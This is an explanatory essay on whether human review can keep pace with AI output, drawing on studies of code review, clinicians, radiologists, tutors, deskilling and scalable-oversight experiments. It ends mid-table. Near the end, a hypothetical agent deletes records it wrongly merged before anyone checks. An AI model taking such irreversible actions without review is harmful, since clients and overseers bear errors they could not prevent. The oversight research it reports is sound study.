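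| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues argue that chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code spread first because users could check the results in seconds. They place this work, which is cheap both to automate and to check, in the "Safe Industrial Zone". As agents take on longer tasks with higher stakes, more work becomes cheap to automate but not to check, which puts it in the "Runaway Risk Zone". They call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap", and predict that it will widen.

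Catalini and colleagues argue that it becomes "privately rational" for a firm in that position to use the output unverified rather than leave the work undone. Suppose that a check costs $150 and catches every error, that 1% of outputs are wrong, and that each wrong one does $40,000 of harm. A check then prevents $400 of harm on average, well above its cost. But if customers and the public bear three-quarters of the harm, the check saves the firm only $100, so the firm does better by skipping it. The earlier rule for when review is worth its cost still applies, but the firm counts only the share of the loss that it pays.

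In the model, the supply of reviewers could also shrink, because automation removes the junior work through which people become experts, and because senior experts record their knowledge in data that trains their replacements. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence when the two systems have the same blind spots.

All of these conclusions come from a mathematical model that its creators have not tested against data. The widening gap follows almost directly from the assumption that one cost falls exponentially while human biology keeps the other high. How slowly verification gets cheaper has to be measured, and it probably differs between kinds of work. The software that highlights likely omissions in medical summaries, for example, reduced reviewers' searching by about a third in one set of hospital records, a far smaller saving than the fall in the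 cost of writing a summary.

### Where the critics disagree

Most critics deny that only people can verify model output. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents can serve every stated goal of code review at lower cost and in greater volume. He agrees that human reviewers cannot keep up, but concludes that firms should stop requiring them. In his view, requiring people to review code that agents write is a dead end that neither scales nor provides meaningful assurance.

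Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, reaches a similar conclusion for the whole economy. His model distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In the model, AGI can do any economically valuable work, so as computing power expands, the economy automates all of the bottleneck work and people keep at most some of the supplementary work. If verification is bottleneck work, machines eventually do it too. Restrepo therefore disagrees with Catalini and colleagues mainly because they make different assumptions about whether checking is a task like any other, and neither model can settle that question.

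*Theory Slop*, a blog post that its author drafted with AI help, argues that the Catalini model is inconsistent because, if AI becomes as capable as the paper predicts, nobody will need to check its work. But an organisation would still need evidence that the system is accurate, and somebody would have to gather it. They could do this by testing the system or sampling its output, without reading every item.

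Another objection in the post is that unverified deployment is not rational for the firm. Lawyers, doctors and engineers can lose their licences over work they sign off, so skipping the check could end a career. In the example above, this would mean that the firm bears more of the $40,000. If it bore all of it, the $150 check would be worth its cost. The objection is strong for licensed professions but weak for a company that sells an unlicensed service to strangers. Even so, some lawyers have filed invented citations despite the penalties.

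Other objections concern how much output there will be and how much of it people can review. *Theory Slop* doubts that output will grow without limit, because computing power costs money and users who pay for each task will choose tasks more carefully. Review capacity could also grow. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that researchers who measured bottlenecks in software development expect better AI to ease those bottlenecks.

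Many organisations already act as if the first premise were false. In a summary of the Catalini paper, MIT Sloan notes that line-by-line review is becoming less workable as systems produce more code than anyone can audit, and the code often ships anyway. The premise is about what organisations ought to do, so this doesn't refute it, but it means slow review limits deployment only where somebody enforces review.

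### Why a queue gets out of hand

A review queue can fail long before output is several times what reviewers can handle. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one reviewer takes items in order, items arrive at random, and some take longer than others. If she can review 10 items a day on average, then:

average turnaround in days = 1 ÷ (10 − items arriving per day)

Turnaround here includes the wait and the review. Multiplying it by the rate at which items arrive gives the average number of items on the reviewer's desk.

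| Items arriving per day | Average turnaround | Average number on her desk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | no stable limit | keeps growing |

Raising the reviewer's load from 8 items a day to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to her work but makes everyone wait four times as long, because items arrive in bunches. If she runs out of drafts on a quiet morning, she cannot use the idle time to review the ones that will arrive in a busy afternoon. Keeping waits short therefore requires a reviewer with spare time, which a manager looking for savings may mistake for waste.

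Returned work adds to the reviewer's load. If she sends back a fifth of the items she reviews, and each comes back to her after correction, 8 new items a day become 10 reviews a day. Her queue then has no stable limit, even though she could comfortably handle 8 reviews a day. A tool that produces more drafts of lower quality increases both the new items she must review and the share she must review again.

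An organisation in this position can let the work wait, restrict what comes in, add reviewers or check less. Waiting does not clear the backlog if work keeps arriving faster than people can review it, and it can create more work because items go out of date. In open-source projects, anyone can propose changes to the code. Ronacher describes projects with so many proposals that some can no longer be merged by the time anyone looks at them. One project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 proposals open in February 2026.

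Ronacher's example of restricting the input is Pi, a project that automatically closes proposals from people its maintainers do not already trust. This protects the reviewers' time but turns away some good work from strangers.

A second reviewer of equal speed doubles capacity, and also shortens turnaround if the two share a queue. When 19 items a day arrive in a shared queue, two reviewers return each item in about one day on average, whereas one reviewer receiving 9.5 items a day takes two. But this gain happens only once. If output doubles every year, the organisation needs two reviewers, then four, then eight, and each of them has to know the subject.

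Spending less time on each review is the easiest remedy and the hardest to detect, because a manager can see the backlog but not the missed errors. A reviewer who handles 10 items in an eight-hour day spends 48 minutes on each. If she cuts that to 40 minutes, she can handle 12, which is enough to clear the backlog if 10 arrive each day, and average turnaround drops to half a day. Suppose that an error takes 20 minutes of searching to find on average, and that her chance of finding it follows the same curve as in Lijo's model of checking time. A 48-minute review then misses about 9% of errors and a 40-minute review about 14%, so the shorter review lets through about 50% more errors.

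### Software firms as a test

Software development is the best place to test the argument because agents already write much of the code and firms keep detailed records. A developer saves changes in small batches called commits, then submits a group of them as a pull request. Colleagues review the pull request, may ask for revisions, and approve it before the code goes into the product.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. They compared changes at firms after they adopted AI coding tools with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted them. The comparison works if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval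 and pilots took at each firm.

The paper exists in several versions with different samples, whose results should not be mixed. Jellyfish announced a preliminary one that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Chen and Stratton issued another in August 2026 and updated it in November. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the November results. The table shows the changes after firms adopted coding agents:

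| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Finished tasks | no significant rise, and a rise above 12% ruled out | 13.7% more, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | longer | 56.1% longer |

A finished task here is a "resolved issue", an item on the firm's list of work whose code has gone into use. Chen and Stratton checked whether firms were finishing bigger tasks, which a simple count would miss. They trained software to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

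The effects in the November version are larger, perhaps because agents improved between March and August, although the sample of firms also changed. In both versions, much of the extra code does not turn into finished work. In the August version, earlier coding assistants, which only suggested code as people typed, increased lines of code by 12%, but this could be due to chance.

The review records suggest why. In the August version, a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents, and reviewers left more comments. This is the double load described above. According to Woodruff, the November version reports 38.6% more comments per change. Both the wait for a reviewer and the review itself became more than 50% longer.

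Firms also moved people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. The typical firm therefore responded to the queue by waiting longer and by adding reviewers from its existing staff. Its choice of reviewers was limited, since 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. Woodruff concludes that firms cannot remove the bottleneck by hiring, because they lack people who understand each part of the system.

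At the end of the November version, Chen and Stratton simulate the following five years. If the pace of review stays the same, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%. These projections could easily be wrong, but Woodruff worries about how executives will read them. A firm can reduce the recorded time to approval with smaller changes and better tests, but it can also do so by approving more changes automatically and rewarding staff for quick approvals.

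*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in finding a shortage of reviewers.

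### What bug reports leave out

Just before he read the November version, Woodruff published an essay claiming that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it with little scrutiny, and that what they ship breaks more often. He withdrew both claims after reading it. Reviews had become longer and produced more comments, and the number of bug reports per developer had not changed significantly or, if anything, had fallen slightly.

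This evidence against the rubber stamp is stronger than it first appears. Suppose that before a firm adopted agents, 20 of every 100 pull requests were faulty, and reviewers caught 15 of them and missed 5. Developers now submit about 136 pull requests for every 100 they submitted before. If the same share were faulty and reviewers caught the same share of the faults, they would miss about 7. To keep the number at 5, they would have to catch about 82% of the faults instead of 75%, and more than that if agents' code is worse than people's, as Chen and Stratton's model implies. A firm that had moved people into review might achieve that.

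But the calculation assumes that every missed fault becomes a bug report, which happens only if someone notices the fault and bothers to report it. Developers who can have an agent fix small bugs in a minute may stop reporting them, so the count could stay level while the number of bugs rose. A simple count also gives a misplaced button the same weight as a failure that shuts down a payment system.

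Woodruff points out that the study contains no data on outages or other incidents. In one of its 21 interviews, an engineer said that AI-generated code had caused outages and that the company then required senior approval for all such code. He adds that firms that pay to have their engineering analysed are probably more disciplined than most.

Bug reports are especially likely to miss security flaws, because a program with a security flaw usually works as its users expect. *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*, a blog post, cites a test by the security firm Veracode in which more than 100 language models each attempted 80 coding tasks. In 45% of cases, the code contained a flaw of a kind on a standard list of the most serious web security risks. Veracode sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The figure describes code before review,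 so it does not show how many flaws reach users. It does show that reviewers have security flaws to catch, and a lack of bug reports about such flaws is little evidence that the code is free of them.

Other faults take months to matter, such as code that works correctly but is so tangled that the next developer has to rewrite it. Researchers can look for such problems in the later history of the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares code by five agents with human code on defect-prone patterns, ease of maintenance, how often developers rewrote it or removed it after approval, and which kinds of security flaw were over-represented. On several measures, quality differed more among the agents than between agents and people. An average over hundreds of firms could therefore hide a serious problem among those that use a poor agent.

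The records also don't show how carefully reviewers read. A review may take longer because the reviewer is studying the code, or because she is doing three other reviews at once and waiting for corrections on all of them. Reviewers could be leaving more comments per change because they are paying closer attention or because there is more to comment on. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Without that test, the evidence suggests that review in these firms has slowed down but has not visibly failed.

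### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows individual developers instead of firms. It combines the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of when each started using AI tools. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similar one who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

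They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is complete. With all three, the number of commits rose by 180%, but the number of releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. The full results, as multiples of activity before adoption, show a decline at every stage:

| Measure | Multiple after adopting all three generations |
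|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, at 0.25. Zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. To see what 0.25 implies, take a single stage that gives equal weight to the incoming work X and the human effort H:

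output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If incoming work (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output also starts at 1. If incoming work doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if incoming work grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. This example uses equal weights for simplicity, but output has a ceiling with any weights. The review-as-limit argument leads to the same prediction.

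Review explains only part of the decline, however. By far the largest drop, from 17.3 times as many lines of code to 2.8 times as many commits, happens before anyone reviews a pull request. Agents may write longer code for the same job, or developers may discard most of what the agents write. Review can affect only the later drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases. Some of that drop could also have other causes, since a team that releases monthly can put twice as many changes into each release.

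*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blog post about the study of the same title, questions the idea of a production line from lines of code to releases, because a single commit often changes fifty files. Its author still finds the simplification useful for showing where human gatekeeping slows things down. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists other possible causes of delay, including product decisions, design reviews, testing, legal compliance and the release process. It also quotes a director of engineering at Anthropic, who said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team any more, and that verification, code review and security now do. The study by Chen and Stratton is better evidence about review, because it measured the delay at that step.

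Demand may be a limit too. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Faster review would not help apps that few people want. The study provides little evidence about errors, because it measured quality only by ratings and downloads, and it does not cover software that companies write for their own use.

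### A cap on scientific papers

One response is to restrict how much people can submit for review. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, uses moderators to screen submissions. In October 2026, it capped the number of papers each person could submit.

A limit per person cannot by itself stop the total number of submissions from growing. Although it restrains someone who would have posted ten papers, a thousand newcomers can still post one each, and co-authors can take turns as the submitter. A limit on the total would protect the moderators better, but arXiv would have to choose which papers to refuse, and someone would have to read them to choose well.

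### The cost of checking in office work

Most office work has no pull requests or moderators, so the time spent checking seldom appears in any record, and people can easily overstate how much time a model saves. Suppose the lawyer needs three hours to write a memorandum herself. With a model, she spends 10 minutes on instructions and gets a draft almost at once, which looks like a saving of 170 minutes. If she then spends 90 minutes checking the draft, the saving is 80 minutes. If one draft in five is so poor that she has to write the memorandum herself after checking it, the average saving falls to 44 minutes. She would lose time by using the model if she had to discard more than about 44% of the drafts.

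Even if AI saves the lawyer time, she may not have more time for each check. AI tools do not automatically shorten the working day, according to Scientific American, which cites a study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Employees at one US technology company took on more tasks and worked faster when they used AI. If the lawyer's firm uses the 44 minutes she saves to give her more memoranda, she will face the same queue as in the earlier example, where the easiest way to keep up is to shorten each review.

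The extra reviewing can also fall on someone other than the person who used the model. When a report took two days to write, that limited how many a manager received. If five employees each wrote one a week, and each report took half an hour to read, she spent two and a half hours reading. If a model lets each of them send four, reading them properly takes ten hours. Harjot Gill, whose company sponsored the survey of engineers, made a similar point about software to Kerner. He said product managers used to choose carefully what to build because engineers' time was expensive, but now that anyone can turn an idea into code, review is the only check left.

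Checking usually takes less total time when the sender does it. If an employee sends a report with an unverified figure to eight colleagues and each spends 15 minutes trying to confirm it, together they spend two hours on a check that might have taken the employee 20 minutes. But an employee who skips the check saves those 20 minutes and faces no consequences unless a colleague finds an error and complains.

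## When the reviewer knows less than the model

Giving reviewers more time helps only if they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A lawyer who knows employment law better than the model will notice when a draft misstates it. If she knows less than the model, she will miss errors outside her knowledge, and some of its correct conclusions will look wrong to her because they rest on rulings she hasn't read. She may also forget what she knows if the model does the work that kept her in practice, and her junior colleagues may never learn it.

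### Experts who reject correct answers

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and gave the probability that a patient had each of several conditions. The researchers scored everyone against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

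The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve it. The radiologists' estimates did move towards the AI's predictions, becoming more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had already seen in the image. The second mistake can make a radiologist's estimate worse than it would have been without the AI. Suppose one in five patients with certain symptoms has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, which raises the odds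 to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. The AI then flags pneumonia, and its flags are also three times as common in patients who have it. If she counts the flag as separate evidence, she triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, or 69%. But if the AI flagged the image because of the same shadow, the flag adds no information and the chance is still 43%.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a radiologist whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would still benefit from it, though less than she could. Given both mistakes, they calculate that a hospital should leave most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist with AI assistance.

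This finding seems to contradict the experiments in which people deferred to wrong advice, but both can be true of the same person. A reviewer who moves halfway towards the AI's estimate, as the pathologists did, moves too far when the AI is wrong and not far enough when it is right.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a similar problem with a language model. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively, for example by crediting effort instead of talent. Participants judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four conditions with a verdict from GPT-4. In each of those conditions, GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20. These are the results when participants saw its verdict without an explanation:

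| | Trained tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with GPT-4's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong verdicts they rejected | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Right verdicts they rejected | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Across all conditions, people did better with AI than without it, but neither group reached the 80% they would have scored by accepting every verdict. In the earlier formula, the tutors had a detection rate of 34% and a false correction rate of 20.6%. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than 38% of the time. For the online workers, the threshold is 35%. GPT-4 was wrong 20% of the time, so both groups added more errors than they removed. Written explanations made people accept more verdicts, both right and wrong, but did not significantly change people's accuracy.

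Chen and colleagues conclude that experts tend to override correct advice. But the tutors in their study, despite their experience, were no more accurate than the online workers when neither group had AI. The study therefore does not show that people who know more make worse reviewers, though it is a reason to test reviewers before relying on their job titles.

It also shows why a reviewer's overall accuracy can mislead. Without AI, participants judged about 70% of responses correctly, but only about 47% of those that GPT-4 misjudged. The same cases were hard for both people and the model.

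### Physicians with and without a model

Medicine has the most direct comparisons of a person, a language model and the two together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in late 2023, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model, while the physicians wrote their own, so part of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians using it may reflect how they used it.

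*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, and list where the two disagreed. Clinicians who saw the model's analysis before answering averaged 85%. Those who answered alone averaged 75%, which rose to 82% when they revised their answers after consulting the model. The model alone averaged 87%.

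Better design therefore seems to have given clinicians much of the benefit that the physicians in the earlier trial missed. Some of the gain may have come from a second look at the case, since the trial had no group that revised its answers without AI. The gap between the clinicians and the model could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to show that they were equally good, and it gave no sign that the clinicians improved on the model. When clinicians revised their final diagnoses and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so using the model sometimes led them to abandon a better answer.

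The clinicians' diagnoses also influenced the model's output. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A reviewer who gives her opinion before asking the model for its analysis may mistake a repeat of her own view for confirmation.

Everett and colleagues ran their trial in the winter of 2024–25, and models have improved greatly since. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite two 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, though many of the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias. This is good evidence for using a model as an adviser, but to justify having a physician review the model's output, a physician and the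 model together would have to do better than the model alone.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a *JAMA* essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who corrects it is likely to make care worse. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Combining people with AI improved results where the people were better, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. They also cite a review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. The four acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of them have financial interests in medical AI companies.

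The meta-analysis's results are less uniform than this summary suggests. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, note that combinations lost accuracy in decision-making tasks but gained in content-creation tasks. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

Average scores also ignore severity, so a physician who lowers the average may still be useful if she occasionally prevents a fatal dose. The physicians, radiologists and tutors in these studies also made their own decisions with AI advice. A reviewer who may overrule the model only when she can point to contrary evidence might change fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but she would also have to let through errors she only suspects.

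### When checking is easier than finding

The best reply to this evidence is that a reviewer does not need to be able to produce an answer to check it. Someone factorising 1,022,117 by hand might have to try 168 prime numbers before reaching one that divides it, but a reviewer told that it equals 1,009 × 1,013 can confirm this with one multiplication. If a model's answers were all this easy to check, a much less capable reviewer could supervise it.

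The advantage depends on what the answer claims. If a model says that some other large number has no factors, a reader with a pocket calculator has to try the primes one by one, which is the work she hoped to avoid. Many professional tasks contain claims of both kinds:

| Task | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal memorandum | A cited ruling exists and contains the quoted words | No contrary ruling exists |
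| Computer program | It gives the right result in a given test | It has no security flaw |
| Staff timetable | Nobody has two shifts at once | No better timetable is possible |
| Diagnosis | A laboratory test confirms it | No other disease explains the symptoms better |

Easy checks compare the answer with something outside it, such as a database or a test result. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a suitably written proof. Hard checks mostly require searching through everything the answer leaves out, or judging quality with the same expertise as the original task. Forecasts are hard to check because the evidence that would settle them does not exist yet.

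A beginner at chess can confirm that a move gives checkmate but cannot tell whether a quiet move in the middle of the game is the best one available. Emanuel and his co-authors write that teams of people and chess computers were once stronger than computers alone, but that by 2017 AI alone had overtaken even the best of these teams.

A weaker judge may therefore be enough for the parts of a task that she can check against outside evidence, provided she acts on the result. Many of the Greek teachers did not fully do so, even with a checklist.

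### Weaker judges of stronger models

AI safety researchers study this problem under the name scalable oversight, which covers methods for letting weaker judges supervise stronger systems. In one such method, called debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending it.

In an influential 2022 experiment, people who discussed hard questions with a model answered more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Even a simple conversation seemed to help. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a less encouraging explanation. Many participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they did not. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than those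 who answered wrongly (4.5 against 5.6), and accuracy was highest among those who sent none. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the transcripts do not prove this explanation.

That strategy works only while the model makes mistakes about things the person knows. Suppose a lawyer knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a model gets 30 of the 100 wrong, including 12 of the 40 she knows. She corrects those 12, which raises the number of right answers from 70 to 82. A better model gets only 5 wrong, all among the 60 questions she cannot answer. She accepts all 5 wrong answers, so the share of errors she catches falls from 40% to zero, although she knows as much as before.

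In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether research could make up for missing knowledge. They gave each of 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions on surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

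Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants did no better after about 16 hours of research each than if they had accepted all its answers. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts thought that on average only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. A failed search is some evidence for an answer, but much less than they seem to have thought. Suppose a reviewer is 75% confident in each answer before her research, which exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Her confidence should rise to 81% if she finds no contradiction and fall to zero if she finds one. Her average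 confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57%, whereas the participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose.

These results may not apply to specialists or to more elaborate methods. In earlier experiments, debate helped judges more than a single adviser did, but the researchers had assigned that adviser to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. That is an easy standard to beat, because a real model usually argues for the answer it considers correct. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which a scalable oversight method helped human judges more than consulting a leading model that chose its own answer.

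### Loss of skill in trained people

A reviewer can also fall behind because she loses skill without practice, as Bainbridge warned about the operators of automated plants. The best-known evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

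*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool's introduction with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

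The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed between the periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested to the Science Media Centre (2025) that this increase in workload could explain the result.

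Another reason for that caution is that when the doctors did use AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% from before its introduction. The tool should have raised the rate if nothing else had changed, so either the patients or working conditions were different, or the doctors had become less thorough even with its help. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy hardly changed, though these were too rare for a precise comparison.

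Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had an average of almost 28 years of experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when it is off. Doctors who have only stopped looking closely might recover quickly, without the retraining that a loss of skill would require.

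A newer trial is consistent with a temporary effect, or with none. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

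| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a fall of about 5 points, so the trial rules out a large lasting loss better than a moderate one. It also measured something different from the Polish study, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors worked without it on some days and used it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

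They also mention a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, although in that time the doctors may have improved for other reasons. Sánchez reviewed the medical literature and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence that AI erodes the skill of experienced professionals is therefore weak and mixed, and nearly all of it concerns a visual task. None of these studies measured whether doctors became worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Unaided detection is still relevant to that question, because when the tool fails to mark an adenoma, the doctor has to find it without help.

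### Juniors who never gain the skill

A junior lawyer has little skill to lose, so measuring her before and after she starts using a model would not reveal the problem. Researchers would have to compare the unaided performance of people who trained with AI and people who trained without it.

The few comparisons of this kind favour AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that junior doctors who had trained with AI detection later performed better on their own than those trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a robot while an AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still outperformed a control group on six measures without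 the guidance. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, by contrast, improved clearly only while the AI was on.

In all three studies, the trainees did the work themselves and the AI acted as a coach. The studies provide little evidence about what happens to a junior lawyer whose firm has a model write every memorandum, because she no longer reads the rulings or decides which of them matter.

The claim that a junior reviewer will not become an expert is supported mainly by argument rather than data. *Deskilling dilemma*, an article on medical training, reasons that doctors learn to recognise diseases through repeated exposure to common cases, and that learners who depend on cues do worse when the cues are missing or misleading. When the model is wrong, its output is a misleading cue. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* similarly warns that heavy reliance on AI may be most harmful early in a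 career. But reviewing might also teach her. If she worked out her own answer before reading each draft, and learned afterwards which was right, she could see far more cases in a year than her predecessors did.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, recommends that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots must fly without autopilot. This would give juniors some of the practice they lose when the model does the work. It would also use up part of the time the firm saves with the model, and the firm would see little benefit for years.

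The delay makes lost apprenticeship harder to detect than fading skill. Suppose a firm has 20 senior reviewers, one retires each year, and training a replacement takes ten years. If the firm stopped training juniors today, it would still have 15 reviewers in five years and might notice nothing wrong. If it resumed training then, it would have only 5 left by the time the first new reviewer was ready.

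## Agents that act before anyone checks

An agent changes files, sends messages and submits forms as it works, so it may cause harm before there is a finished result to inspect. A draft memorandum, by contrast, has no effect until a lawyer sends it, so she can prevent harm by reviewing it at any time before then.

Mistakes also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. An early mistake can spoil later steps even if the agent carries them out correctly.

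A person can approve each step an agent takes, watch it work or inspect the result afterwards. OpenAI promised the first two kinds of check when it launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study published by the research institute Data & Society, quotes the company's assurance that users are "always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and they can interrupt it at any time. But an agent can ask too often for anyone to consider each request, or act too fast for anyone to interrupt.

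### An agent tidies a client database

Suppose a manager at the lawyer's firm asks an agent to merge duplicate entries in a shared client database. The agent treats two records as duplicates if the name and address match, which gives 412 pairs. In six of these pairs, the records belong to a parent and child who share a name and a home. For each pair, the agent combines the details in one record and deletes the other. That night, the billing system emails invoices to the addresses in the database.

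| Stage | What a check could do | Prevent or discover? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes the matching rule | Add date of birth to the rule, which avoids all six wrong merges | Prevent |
| Agent lists the 412 pairs | Remove any wrong pairs the manager notices | Prevent |
| Agent merges and deletes records | Stop the merges that remain | Prevent in part |
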